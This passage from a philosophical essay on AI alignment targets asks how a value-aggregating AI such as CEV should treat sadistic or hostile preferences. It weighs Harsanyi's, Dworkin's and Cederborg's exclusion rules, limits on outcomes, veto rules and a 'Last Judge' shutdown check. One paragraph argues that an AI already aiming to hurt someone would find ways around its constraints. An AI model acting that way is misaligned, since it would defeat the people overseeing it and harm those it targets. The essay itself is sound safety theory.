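The last rule does help. The victim concedes only the least the sadist would accept to forgo the harm, which depends only on how much he wants to cause it. A crueler wish therefore no longer brings more power, at least in the simple case. The rule achieves this by giving the victim all the gains from the deal, whereas a Nash bargain would divide them.

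But the rule still gives the sadist the right to hurt people unless they pay him. It also measures everything in money. If a very rich sadist valued the harm at $2,000 and his victim could offer only $1,000 to avoid it, the harm would produce the highest total, so the rule would select it and the victim would get no compensation.

Diffractor calls the kinder fallback an unsatisfying solution. A game can have many fallbacks in which each player responds as well as possible to the others, with no obvious way to choose among them. In larger groups, what a coalition could achieve alone depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights, so the designer would have to assume one or the other. One commenter added that players would have an incentive to change their own preferences before the bargain. In the table, a threatener who came to enjoy the harm would raise his payment under the kinder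 fallback from nothing to $550.

Another approach leaves the terms of the deal alone and tries to make failure less terrible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Roughly, the agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. A threatener loses nothing if failed talks lead to a milder punishment, as long as his victim concedes just as much. A sadist would lose some of the suffering he wants whenever talks failed, so the change isn't an improvement for him unless he gets something in return.

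### A fallback that everyone would accept

Some of these baselines would protect ordinary people from most sadists, especially sadists who also want other things and can accept a substitute. But none can satisfy both a man who believes he has an absolute duty to see heretics suffer and the heretics themselves, because he rejects any baseline that keeps them safe if bargaining fails, and they reject any that doesn't.

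Asking what people would have agreed to in advance doesn't help either. The researcher Andrew Critch suggested that respect for people's boundaries might serve as a fallback that everyone had tacitly accepted. In the exchange with davidad, Cederborg objects that Gregg and Jeff would never have accepted it. A veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know who they will turn out to be, would change their answer only if it also removed their belief that heretics must suffer, and they would be horrified to lose that belief. Cederborg concludes that any fallback worth having must be one that people like Gregg and Jeff find abhorrent.

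## Excluding hostile preferences and setting absolute limits

Moving the disagreement point leaves the sadist's wish in the bargain, so the other parties must still outvote him, compensate him or hope he accepts a substitute. A designer could instead exclude the wish, or forbid the outcome he wants regardless of anyone's preferences. Both steps abandon the idea of bargaining over people's values as they are.

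### Deleting hostile preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi asks people to judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. This ranks societies by their average utility, which can justify cruelty. Suppose 50,000 people fill an arena to watch a lion maul one prisoner. If each spectator gains 1 unit of utility and the prisoner loses 10,000, the show raises total utility by 40,000. By Harsanyi's standard, someone with an equal chance of being any of these people should vote for the show.

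Harsanyi avoided this result by leaving antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, out of the sum. He thought that moral duties to other people rest on goodwill, which may require us to help someone get what he wants but can't require us to help him hurt a third person for fun. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his other wishes, such as those for food, company or a monument, count as much as anyone's.

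This filter would change both earlier examples, in which 1 percent of people are sadists and a lottery chooses a dictator if talks fail. In Case A, where the sadists also like a harmless monument, the calculation would treat a sadistic dictator as someone who wants only the monument. The weighted Nash solution would then give the monument 1 percent of the resources instead of 3 percent. In Case B, where the sadists want nothing except punishments, they would have no stake in the outcome and everyone would get heaven.

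Critics object that Harsanyi brought in a moral judgement that his theory was supposed to do without. The exclusion conflicts with one of his axioms, that every Pareto improvement is a moral improvement. If a man wants to watch an old film of a shipwreck because he enjoys the passengers' terror, and nobody else cares whether he sees it, the axiom implies that it is better if he watches, but under the exclusion his wish gives no reason to show it to him. Harsanyi could keep both by applying the axiom only to preferences that are not excluded, but an axiom he considered hardly objectionable would then depend on a disputed list of bad motives.

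The list is also hard to apply. A worker who resents his employer's fortune may be envious, or he may think his wages are unfair. A man who wants heretics to burn will deny feeling any malice and say he wants justice.

A separate test in Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) discards preferences that aren't really the person's own, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands dozens of times a day. Harsanyi thought that the more pointless a behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. This test might remove the hostile preferences of someone who can't stop hating but wishes he could, though it would not remove those of a believer whose creed includes a reason why heretics must suffer.

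### Preferences about how other people fare

In the same 1992 paper, Harsanyi wanted to leave out all *external preferences*, including kind ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had distinguished these from personal preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about what the person holding it will have or do, while an external preference is about what other people will have or do. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences undermines the promise to treat everyone as an equal. If healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to white patients, counting their wish makes a black patient's chance of treatment depend on how much other people respect him.

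Dworkin thought well-meaning external preferences were a problem too. Suppose a town must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Forty-five people want the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if the admirers' preferences count. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

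The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the vote in this example counts each swimmer and each admirer only once, and that ignoring the admirers would treat them as less than equal. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, shares some of Dworkin's unease. If everyone cared about everyone else, helping a person would be good for her mainly because of its effects on others, which seems odd. But Tomasik suspects it seems odd only because real people care mostly about themselves. He also points out that wishes to reduce poverty or prevent human rights abuses are wishes about the outside world, so a rule against external preferences would exclude the wishes of reformers along with those of persecutors.

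Ignoring external preferences, as Dworkin proposed in order to protect people from contempt, would be dangerous in a value bargain, because minds that the AI creates later depend entirely on how much the parties care about them. Suppose 1 percent of people want to fill their share of space with realistic simulated wars for entertainment, and don't care whether the soldiers suffer. Everyone else's objection is an external preference, but the wish for entertainment is personal, so the rule would count only the wish. If the fallback is an empty universe and the others think the wars are 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the weighted Nash solution gives the wars about 0.01 percent of the resources when the objections count. When they don't, the wars get 1 percent, which means about a hundred times as much suffering.

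Excluding external preferences might also fail to stop some sadists. A man who tortures for pleasure can describe his wish as a personal one. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often mixed together, and doubted that any political process could separate them. He regarded individual rights as a substitute, because they block the decisions that external preferences are most likely to have produced. An AI that understood people's values in detail might be able to separate the two, but it would still need a rule for a wish that is both personal and external.

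### Preferences that people disown

In his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin looked for a reason to exclude nasty preferences that the people who hold them might accept. He pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences, and that they often set aside their meaner wishes when they take part in a public decision. A voter may dislike her neighbour and still be ashamed to vote for a policy just to hurt him. Ignoring her dislike respects her own judgement about which of her wishes should count.

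Yudkowsky built something similar into CEV. The AI would check whether a person wants a desire to count before working out what the person wants done. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill an acquaintance because he hates him, though he says he is protecting other people. But Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

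Goodin's justification doesn't apply to people who approve of their own hostility. The fanatic in Cederborg's parliament isn't ashamed of wanting heretics to suffer, and might be ashamed if he stopped wanting this. Excluding his preference therefore overrules his considered judgement.

One shortcut is to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Yudkowsky objects that somebody has to decide that compassion is good and hatred is bad. He would prefer to extrapolate people's ability to make that judgement, as part of their wish to be better people. This is more respectful, but it doesn't protect against people who have no such wish.

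### A say over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes adding a rule to the parliament. A preference about any person in the bargain would count only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The rule doesn't require anyone to draw up a list of hostile motives.

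The rule removes the source of the punishers' power. Their wish for the maximum punishment is about heretics, but it shows no concern for the heretics' well-being and the heretics don't approve of it, so the fanatics' delegates can't base their votes on it. The other delegates then don't have to fear the maximum punishment, so they have no reason to accept a lesser one. The rule also protects the 49 percent from a majority that would mildly enjoy hurting them. No change of fallback did this without giving power to small groups of punishers.

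| Preference | Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences | Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fanatic wants heretics to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored unless the heretics approve |
| A healthy woman wants sick strangers to recover | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
| A widow wants her husband's murderer to suffer | Depends on whether this is malice | Ignored | Ignored unless the murderer approves |
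| A gamer wants simulated wars and doesn't care about the soldiers | Counted | Counted | Counted, if the soldiers have no protection of their own |

Cederborg places the protection at the stage where the AI adopts its goals because he doubts that anything could protect Steve later. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that a clever AI that already had the goal of hurting Steve would find ways around its constraints. Even if Steve were unselfish, the AI could hurt him by attacking whatever he cares about.

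The same essay uses a man called Dave to show how much difference the rule makes. Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. They all feel equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and nobody has views about personal autonomy. An AI that did what the group wanted would alter Dave, while one that gave him a say over preferences about him would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI that gives people this say can also be an AI that does what a group wants, so adopting the rule means abandoning CEV and every similar proposal.

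Cederborg calls the feature necessary for safety but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is harder to accept. A group that happened to wish everyone well would treat Steve kindly even if he had no say, so the feature can be necessary only in the sense that Steve has no assurance of safety without it. Whether another safeguard could give him that assurance depends on whether an AI would get around every limit on what it may do.

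### Hard cases for the rule

The rule depends on what it means for a preference to be *about* someone. Suppose a man wants to turn the Earth into an enormous sculpture and doesn't care what happens to the people on it. If a preference is about Steve only when Steve features in what the person wants, the rule allows this preference, even though satisfying it would kill Steve. If 1 percent of people wanted something of this kind and it was 100 times as bad for the others as heaven is good, Yudkowsky's lottery would again be worth −0.01, without anyone being malicious.

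A wider reading would cover every preference whose fulfilment affects Steve, but it would let anyone block almost any large project. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 3,000.

The narrow reading also fails to exclude the preferences of some of the punishers who made Pareto improvements impossible. The rule excludes a man's objection to an AI curing a heretic's cancer, because that objection is about the heretic. But another man may object to being governed by an AI that neglects its moral duties, and he could say that this preference is about the AI. His vote would matter little in a parliament, but he could still block everything if every party had a veto.

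Punishing criminals raises a different difficulty. A convicted murderer probably won't approve of other people's wish that he suffer, so that wish doesn't count. His neighbours' wish to be safe still does, and the AI could confine him if nothing gentler would protect them. The rule would therefore keep protection and deterrence but drop retribution, which many people consider part of justice. A designer might reply that before he killed anyone, the murderer would have approved of punishing murderers. But if earlier approval is enough, the rule might also count the fanatics' wish to punish a heretic who grew up among them, since he may have approved of punishing heretics as a boy.

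The exception for concern is also open to abuse. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. Extrapolation would correct a factual mistake about souls, but some people's values include the view that a wrongdoer is better off getting what he deserves. Their wish to punish him could pass as concern for his well-being.

Harsanyi offers a way to close this gap. He argues that a person's interests must be defined by what that person would prefer if well informed. His reasons are that it would be wrong to impose other people's values on a competent adult, and that there are no rational grounds for treating those values as superior. Under his definition, the inquisitor is showing concern for the heretic only if the heretic, knowing all the facts, would want the pain.

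Harsanyi limits this to competent adults. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that took her desires too literally might turn her into what he calls an "autistic super-infant", and her horrified parents would have no say. Somebody else has to decide what counts as concern for children.

Cederborg's rule, as stated, covers only the people whose values the AI consults, so it doesn't protect victims who don't exist yet. A designer could extend it to every mind that a plan would create. This would be easier than including those minds in the bargain, because nobody would have to choose among countless possible minds in advance. For each plan, the AI would check whether the minds in it would approve of the preferences that shaped their lives.

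But a sadist could then ask for minds that approve of being tortured. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. The pig is in real agony and doesn't enjoy it, but its desire only gets stronger. Such a mind might result if a distress signal had its sign flipped on the way to the part of the brain that controls motivation. Tomasik is inclined to give more weight to what most of the brain feels than to the resulting desire. On that view, the pig's approval shouldn't make the torture permissible, and the AI needs some standard besides approval.

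Harm to those Steve loves is easiest to handle when it is meant to hurt him. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the AI creates minds for each heretic to care about and then torments them. If the fanatics want this because it hurts the heretic, their preference is about the heretic and doesn't count. If someone wants to torment the same minds for reasons unrelated to the heretic, the heretic's approval is irrelevant, and the minds are safe only if they have their own protection. Steve's daughter would have it, but his dog would not. Extending Steve's say to everyone he loves would give people who love all humanity a say over everything, and would let a possessive father block other people's hopes for his grown daughter.

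### A limit on outcomes

These cases are a reason to forbid some outcomes directly. A designer might rule that no agreement may cause any mind extreme suffering, whoever wants it and whether or not the victim approves. The limit wouldn't depend on anyone's motives, so it would apply to the sculptor, the inquisitor and the designer of Tomasik's pig.

The limit must also apply when talks fail. Suppose it covers only agreements, and the parties are those of Case B, in which the sadists care only about punishment. The limit rules out the lesser punishment, and the sadists won't accept heaven, so talks fail. If the lottery is real, everyone then faces a 1 percent chance of the maximum punishment. The lottery is worth about −9,999 to an ordinary person, compared with −100 for the lesser punishment. The designer would have made the victims' prospects far worse by blocking the compromise and leaving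 the threat in place.

If the limit also binds whoever wins the lottery, it caps what sadists can demand, however terrible their real wishes are. Suppose the worst permitted outcome is 10 times as bad as heaven is good. If 1 percent of the participants are sadists, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 to everyone else, and they would give up at most 11 percent of heaven's value to avoid it.

A limit on how much any one mind may suffer doesn't restrict how many minds suffer, so sadists could still inflict suffering up to that limit on as many minds as their resources allow. With 1 percent of the Virgo Supercluster, they could keep 10<sup>21</sup> biological humans in misery just short of extreme.

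A limit on the total amount of severe suffering would be too strict for a very large civilisation. If the supercluster held 10<sup>23</sup> people and each had a single hour of severe pain in a long and happy life, that would be about 10<sup>19</sup> years of severe pain, roughly a million times the combined length of all human lives so far. The designer would have to forbid this civilisation or set the limit so high that it also allowed a great deal of torture. A limit on the share of minds that may suffer would not become stricter as the civilisation grew, but it would allow more torture. A ban on causing severe suffering on purpose targets the sadists more directly, but it again needs a test of motive and would not prevent the gamer's simulated wars.

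### Making it easier to say no

Another kind of limit doesn't specify what is forbidden but makes it easier to block a plan than to approve one, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. His example was a distant future self with an 80 percent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. He thought the AI should be slow to act on approval from such a remote and uncertain source, but should pay close attention to its objections.

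In the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might then pass a law letting anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Only the 20 percent would object, because the law wouldn't harm any of the voters. If the rule let a fifth of the population block a proposal, the 20 percent would stop this one.

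Yudkowsky demoted the rule because it could create so much inertia that people might never agree to large improvements on the programmers' first attempt. He was especially wary of making compromise a permanent requirement, because people would then have to compromise on how to remove it.

The size of the blocking group poses another problem. If it takes 5 percent of people to block a plan, a persecuted group that makes up 1 percent can't protect itself. Lowering the threshold to 1 percent would give that group a veto, but an equally small group of sadists could then block a cure for malaria until the others paid them. To help only the victims, the designer would have to restrict the veto to plans that harm the people using it, which again requires a standard for harm.

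Yudkowsky also considered giving a veto to one person, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the AI down. The programmers could stop the AI too, but they were not to adjust its results. However, anyone who can reject one design after another can still influence the outcome. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who disliked the first result might fairly try about three designs, which would give them about 1.6 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 3) of influence over the future. Searching through sixteen designs would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to do that.

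Cederborg accepts that a last judge could prevent a disaster, but warns that the safeguard might fail. The judge would be an extrapolated version of a human being, and ordinary humans would have to define the extrapolation. If they got it wrong, the judge might approve of something horrific.

### Deciding what counts as extreme suffering

If the designers decide where extreme suffering begins, they impose their own view on everyone. They could leave more of the decision to the sufferers by defining it as suffering so bad that the person enduring it would not accept anything in return for letting it continue. Tomasik observes that people in mild pain will usually endure more of it in exchange for some pleasure later, but if the pain gets bad enough, they might refuse any amount of pleasure, at least while the pain lasts.

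This definition doesn't work well for people who accept terrible pain for reasons other than pleasure. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A strict ban would have forced the drugs on him. An exception for people who consent would respect his choice, but Tomasik's pig would also qualify. The designer could perhaps allow the exception only when nobody had created the person to obtain that consent, and only for as long as the person could stop the pain at will.

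An absolute limit is also hard to set because we don't know which minds can suffer. If the AI must avoid even the slightest chance of extreme suffering, it can do almost nothing, since it can't be certain that its own subprograms feel nothing. Tomasik is willing to give even a thermostat an extremely small moral weight. A designer might therefore apply the limit only to types of program that have, say, at least a 1 percent chance of being able to suffer. A program with a 0.9 percent chance would then be allowed in unlimited numbers. If the AI ran 10<sup>20</sup> copies in conditions that would be torture for anything able to feel them, there would be a 0.9 percent chance of 10<sup>20</sup> victims.

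Small risks also add up. An AI that ran 1,000 unrelated types of program, each with a 0.1 percent chance of suffering extremely, would have a 63 percent chance of breaking the limit at least once. Applying the threshold to the whole future instead of to each decision would avoid this. But the AI would then have to divide the allowed risk among everything it would ever do, and the limit would work much like a very heavy penalty.

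The principle people use for judging one another's feelings, which Harsanyi called the similarity postulate, gives little help in deciding whether an imitation of a torture victim suffers. It holds that if two people behave in exactly the same way, it would be arbitrary to suppose that only one of them has feelings. Taken literally, this would also apply to a perfect imitation, so the limit would rule out the substitute that might have satisfied some sadists. But Harsanyi's argument relied on how alike human beings are, and a program built to imitate pain may resemble a person only in its behaviour.

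### Whether exclusion gives up neutrality

A bargain among values appealed to people because nobody had to decide whose values were right. Designers who delete some preferences or forbid some outcomes are making that decision, and people whose values they reject have less reason to trust them. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV partly for this reason. He expected people to add one later, perhaps permanently, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

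He tested his own advice by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future and asked themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew to do in their place. He wouldn't listen if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they have to look for advice that each side would want the other to follow. A rule to ignore evil preferences fails this test, since each side would use it to ignore the other. Cederborg's rule does better because it depends less on the programmers' opinion of anyone's values. Under it, an atheist could reject the programmers' wish to punish him even if they considered him wicked.

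A power to exclude is also tempting to misuse. Antinatalists think it wrong to bring new people into existence, and most of them want to spare those people suffering. When the fallback is an empty universe, they have so much leverage that the others could gain almost the whole future by excluding antinatalism as hostile to humanity. In Case C, which has the same fallback, a sadistic minority of 1 percent reduces the others' gains by only about 1 percent, so the others would gain far less by excluding it. The pressure to exclude a group depends on how much it can obstruct the bargain, and the most obstructive groups may not be the most cruel.

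None of the rules handles antinatalism cleanly. Harsanyi's list of antisocial motives shouldn't cover it, but someone who found the view monstrous might doubt that its supporters meant well. Dworkin's rule would ignore it, along with most people's wish for humanity to continue. Cederborg's rule would count the antinatalists' wish as concern for a possible child only if never existing can be good for someone. Philosophers dispute that, so whoever interpreted the rule would decide whether antinatalists' preferences counted.

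Defenders of exclusion can reply that the original bargain was never neutral. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". A random-dictator baseline gives extra power to people who want to hurt others, while a majority-rule fallback gives it to any solid majority. Equalising the variance of everyone's utilities favours someone who wants only one thing. If, as Cederborg argues, humanity has no collective will until somebody chooses a method for combining preferences, then refusing to count hostile ones doesn't distort a will that already existed.

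The reply shows that designers can't avoid a moral choice, but some choices leave more room for abuse than others. A rule that gives every person the same say over preferences about them is easier to check than a list of forbidden motives, and harder to turn quietly against an unpopular group. The rule still isn't neutral between values, since a man who believes he must see heretics punished loses what matters most to him. Cederborg doesn't claim that it is. He says the parliament's flaw isn't bad in any "objective" sense, and that someone who hated all humans would have no reason to want it fixed.
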